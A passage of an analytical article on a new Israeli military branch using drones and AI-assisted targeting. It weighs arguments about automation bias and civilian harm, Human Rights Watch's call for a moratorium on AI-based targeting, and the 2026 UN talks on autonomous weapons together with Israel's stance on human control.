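Israeli jurists who defend the IDF's approach acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that it is hard to see how an AI system reaches its results, but they argue that training and procedures can control both problems. In their view, commanders should know which data a system uses, how it weighs them and where it is likely to fail, but don't need to understand every calculation. Simulations can teach commanders to notice when a system behaves strangely. In the IDF's target room, legal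 advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the system's suggestions, and only a military commander can decide to use force.

This defence is reasonable for a planned air strike, and it suits the new branch in one respect, because an arm with its own schools could train all operators to the same standard. That was impossible when infantry units bought drones with donated money. However, a soldier with a drone at the edge of a village has no team of lawyers to consult. The defence also depends on commanders following the procedures under pressure, and soldiers who worked with Lavender dispute that commanders did so.

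Better data could also protect civilians. Shereshevsky accepts that military AI may improve the ability to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A drone that watches a house all morning may show that three children went in and did not come out, which a phone-based estimate for the district could not show. But Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, told Nature that "there is no evidence that AI lowers civilian deaths" and that the opposite may be true, according to *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets*. The IDF says its tools have reduced harm but has not published figures that could be used to check this.

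When Zamir promised that the branch would save lives, he probably meant soldiers' lives. That is a serious argument, since hundreds of soldiers died in these wars. Using robots could also help civilians. A soldier who meets a stranger in a doorway may have only a second to decide whether to shoot. If a robot goes in first, its operator can wait, ask the person to step outside, or risk losing the robot.

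The law arguably expects more of an operator who is out of danger, because what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, and waiting is much more feasible when no soldier is at risk. But safety alone does not make operators patient. The drone pilots in Rafah, for example, were far from the people they killed. The IDF would therefore have to write this expectation into its orders.

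### What Human Rights Watch wants

In its June briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until governments have rules to exclude unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, ensure meaningful human control and prevent decisions that are nominally human but effectively automated. Systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable enough for investigators to reconstruct what they had done. The organisation also wants governments to disclose immediately how their militaries use AI in attacks and how this affects civilians, and it wants people harmed by these systems to have accessible ways to seek redress.

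The briefing covers decision-support systems and leaves out autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty. Its demands would therefore affect the branch's machines differently:

- The moratorium would stop an operator from relying on software that identifies an armed man in a drone's video.
- The treaty would ban or restrict a munition that finds and attacks its own targets.
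- Neither would affect a quadcopter that a soldier steers and aims without AI, although the most detailed testimony about unlawful drone attacks in Gaza concerns machines of this kind.

The word "basis" could also cause an argument, because the IDF says a suggestion from the Gospel can never be the only basis for a target and might claim that it already complies. Demanding disclosure would be more useful, because records of what else analysts consulted could show whether that claim is true.

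Human Rights Watch published the briefing three months before Zamir announced the branch, and Shereshevsky's essay appeared in May. Their criticisms of military AI apply to parts of the branch, though neither piece was written in response to it.

### The UN talks and Israel's position

Four days before Zamir's speech in Haifa, a group of government experts in Geneva finished three years of talks on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A draft from the group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage a target without human intervention.

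The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final wording on 4 September. The wording covers what a system is capable of, even if its makers designed it for something else. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished an attack on a specific group of targets that soldiers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from an attack on a category of targets within which the machine chooses. If an officer sends a munition against three launchers that a drone has just filmed, soldiers have chosen the group, but if the officer tells it to attack any launcher in the valley, the machine chooses the target and the munition fits the description of an autonomous weapon.

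The experts adopted their report by consensus that night. In den Bosch told delegates at a preparatory meeting the following week that the report calls for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks are lawful (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Israel could have blocked this text under the consensus rule but did not. Accepting it commits Israel to little, since the report is not a treaty and Turkey stated that the wording created no new legal standard.

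Russia, the United States and some other states had weakened the text by removing references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text also lost its requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had linked these requirements to the ban on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit. In den Bosch said the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But without traceability, investigators would have less to rely on after a mistake.

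In a 2024 submission to the UN, Israel said that existing law is sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons and that these weapons can help armies obey it. It also wrote that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons, and that such control is "not an end in and of itself". Israel (2019) had said that human judgement would always be an integral part of any process involving autonomous weapons.

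The two statements are compatible, but together they amount to a weaker commitment than the earlier one seems to make. An officer who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target exercises judgement, even if a machine then decides whom to kill. The IDF says that people selected the targets in Gaza, but Israel's legal position would allow the new branch to leave that choice to machines.

At the review conference in November, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. Military powers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. At the UN General Assembly, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But parties to the weapons convention decide by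 consensus, so one government can block a treaty that most others want.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether the accord would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States, so Israel's part in the outcome may have been small. Even a binding treaty would apply only to states that joined it, and Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I in almost 50 years. For at least the branch's first two years, limits on its machines' autonomy will have to come from existing law and the IDF's own orders.
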